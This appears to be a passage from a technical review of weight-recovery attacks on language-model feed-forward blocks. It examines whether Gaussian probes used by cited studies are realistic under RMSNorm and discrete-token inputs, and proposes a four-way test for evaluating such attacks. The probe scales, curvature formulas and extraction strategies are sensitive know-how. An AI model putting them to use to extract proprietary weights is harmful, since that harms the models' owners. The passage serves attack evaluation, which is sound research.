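In weight recovery, synthetic vectors serve as the attacker's queries, so it matters whether an attacker could submit them. Hasan and Vassilev define their attack for any permitted set of inputs, including a neighbourhood of natural states, but their main tests allowed every vector. They used Gaussian inputs to find the weight directions and 12,000 natural inputs to fit the remaining parameters. They didn't try to find the directions from natural inputs, so their results don't show how much the attack depends on choosing inputs freely.

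The attack on gated blocks depends heavily on comparing very short input vectors with very long ones. Shi and Fu use SwiGLU probes whose coordinates have standard deviations of 0.04, about 4 and 30. In the first step on Qwen3-0.6B, the probes use 192 coordinates and set the other 832 to exactly zero, which gives vectors with lengths of about 0.55, 56 and 416.

RMSNorm would rule out this range of inputs in a complete model. If s is the learned scale and h the width, every vector z that leaves the normalisation step satisfies

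Σ (zᵢ/sᵢ)² = h

This is the equation of an ellipsoid centred on the origin. If the learned scale is 1 in every coordinate and the width is 1,024, all normalised vectors have length 32. With an uneven scale, the length can vary with direction, but each direction has only one possible length. To cover the probes' range of lengths, the largest entry of s would have to be at least 750 times the smallest.

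The same restriction applies to the curvature measurements. The published formula for a second derivative along one coordinate uses three inputs on a straight line, but normalised inputs lie on an ellipsoid, which a line can meet in at most two points. The formula therefore can't work with normalised inputs, however small the step is. An attacker would need a different formula that uses points along the curved surface.

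The ellipsoid contains the opposite of every point on it, so normalisation alone doesn't rule out pairs x and −x. Text might still never produce such a pair. If natural states at the block's input share a large common component, as the final states in the Llama model do, the opposite of a natural state points away from nearly all the others.

This argument is inferred from the architecture; Shi and Fu don't discuss normalisation. It fits the Llama design, in which each feed-forward block receives the output of RMSNorm multiplied by a learned scale, with no bias added. A bias, which most LayerNorm models have, would shift the ellipsoid away from the origin, and the negative of a permitted input would then usually not be permitted. RMSNorm also adds a small constant to the denominator, so a state that was almost zero before normalisation could end up well inside the ellipsoid. The median value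 of 0.2 in Llama 2 7B suggests that ordinary states are far from zero. For Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B, a tester should check these details in the model's code before relying on the argument.

The restriction also doesn't prove that the weights are safe. An attacker could make a single hidden unit's gate input small without making x short, by choosing x nearly perpendicular to that unit's gate row. No vector of 1,024 coordinates can be nearly perpendicular to all 3,072 gate rows of a Qwen block unless those rows span fewer than 1,024 dimensions. A different attack might still combine many directions of x instead of many lengths, but the published results don't show how accurate it would be.

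Prompts restrict the inputs further, because they are sequences of discrete tokens and so reach only a countable set of points in a continuous space. A Gaussian probe therefore has probability zero of landing exactly on one of those points. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a similar result for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* shows that, under standard assumptions about training, a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt produces.

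An attacker could choose a steering vector that forces one match, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the two sequences of states would almost surely differ again at the next token. They also ran SIPIT, which recovers prompts from hidden states, on steered states from three open models, and it found no matching prompt.

How close a prompt's hidden state can come to a desired input matters more for extraction, and the theorem doesn't cover this. The number of possible prompts doesn't determine it either, because their states may cluster in a small part of the space. Placing a point within 10 percent of a vector's length from every possible direction in 4,096 dimensions takes roughly 10⁴⁰⁹⁵ points, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives that many prompts of about 910 tokens. Only a search on a real model could establish how much of the space their states cover.

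### A four-way test

A tester can find out how much a result depends on the choice of states by running the same attack on four kinds.

| States | How the tester makes them | What a change from the row above would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | Draws independent coordinates, scaled to the average natural length | – |
| Matched Gaussian | Draws vectors with the mean and covariance of natural states | The attack is affected by the common component or by unequal directions |
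| Held-out text | Runs documents that the attacker hasn't used through the model | The attack is affected by something the mean and covariance leave out, such as very large coordinates or links between tokens |
| Chosen tokens | Runs prompts designed to help the attacker | Control over the text makes a difference |

To draw a matched Gaussian state, the tester factors the covariance matrix of the natural states as LLᵀ and computes μ + Lz, where μ is their mean and z is a standard Gaussian vector. Estimating the covariance takes many more states than each state has dimensions. With too few, the synthetic states would vary in too few directions, and the tester would mistake an effect of the small sample for a property of the model. The tester should use the same number of states, arithmetic precision and tuning effort for every kind of state, and should train a learned attacker separately on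 each kind.

If the matched Gaussian and the held-out text give different scores, the tester can repeat the text test with one token from each document. This removes the dependence between tokens from the same document but keeps the very large coordinates, so the tester can distinguish these two possible causes of the difference.

To test weight recovery, the tester has to choose hidden states both for querying the block and for scoring the copy. A copy built from Gaussian queries might have an error of 0.1 percent on Gaussian inputs and 10 percent on text, and a single combined test would hide the difference. If the queries are made by choosing tokens, the tester would search for prompts whose states come close to the desired queries, report the remaining distance, and run the attack on the states those prompts produce. One version of the test could give the attacker those states. Another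 could give only the prompts, because someone attacking a secret model wouldn't normally know what enters a block.

Published studies have run parts of this test. Belikov and Fedotov attacked masked natural states and used Gaussian vectors only to shield them. Bell also used natural states and added Gaussian noise to hide them. Shi and Fu used Gaussian inputs both to query the blocks and to score the copies, which they list among their limitations. Hasan and Vassilev used both Gaussian queries and natural inputs for fitting, and scored the result on test images. Yi and colleagues came closest to testing chosen tokens when they attacked KV-Cloak with a prompt that repeated one token. None of these studies compares all four kinds of state or replaces the hidden states with samples from a matched Gaussian.

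For gated blocks, the tester could start with an experiment that needs no search for prompts. They would rescale each existing Gaussian probe to satisfy the ellipsoid equation and adapt the curvature formula to the surface. Shi and Fu found that the error in the recovered gate lengths rose from 0.19 to 0.39 percent when they increased the smallest probe scale from 0.04 to 0.12. With a learned scale of 1, the ellipsoid would fix the typical coordinate at 1, and Shi and Fu report that they did not recover the gate lengths when all probes had the same scale.
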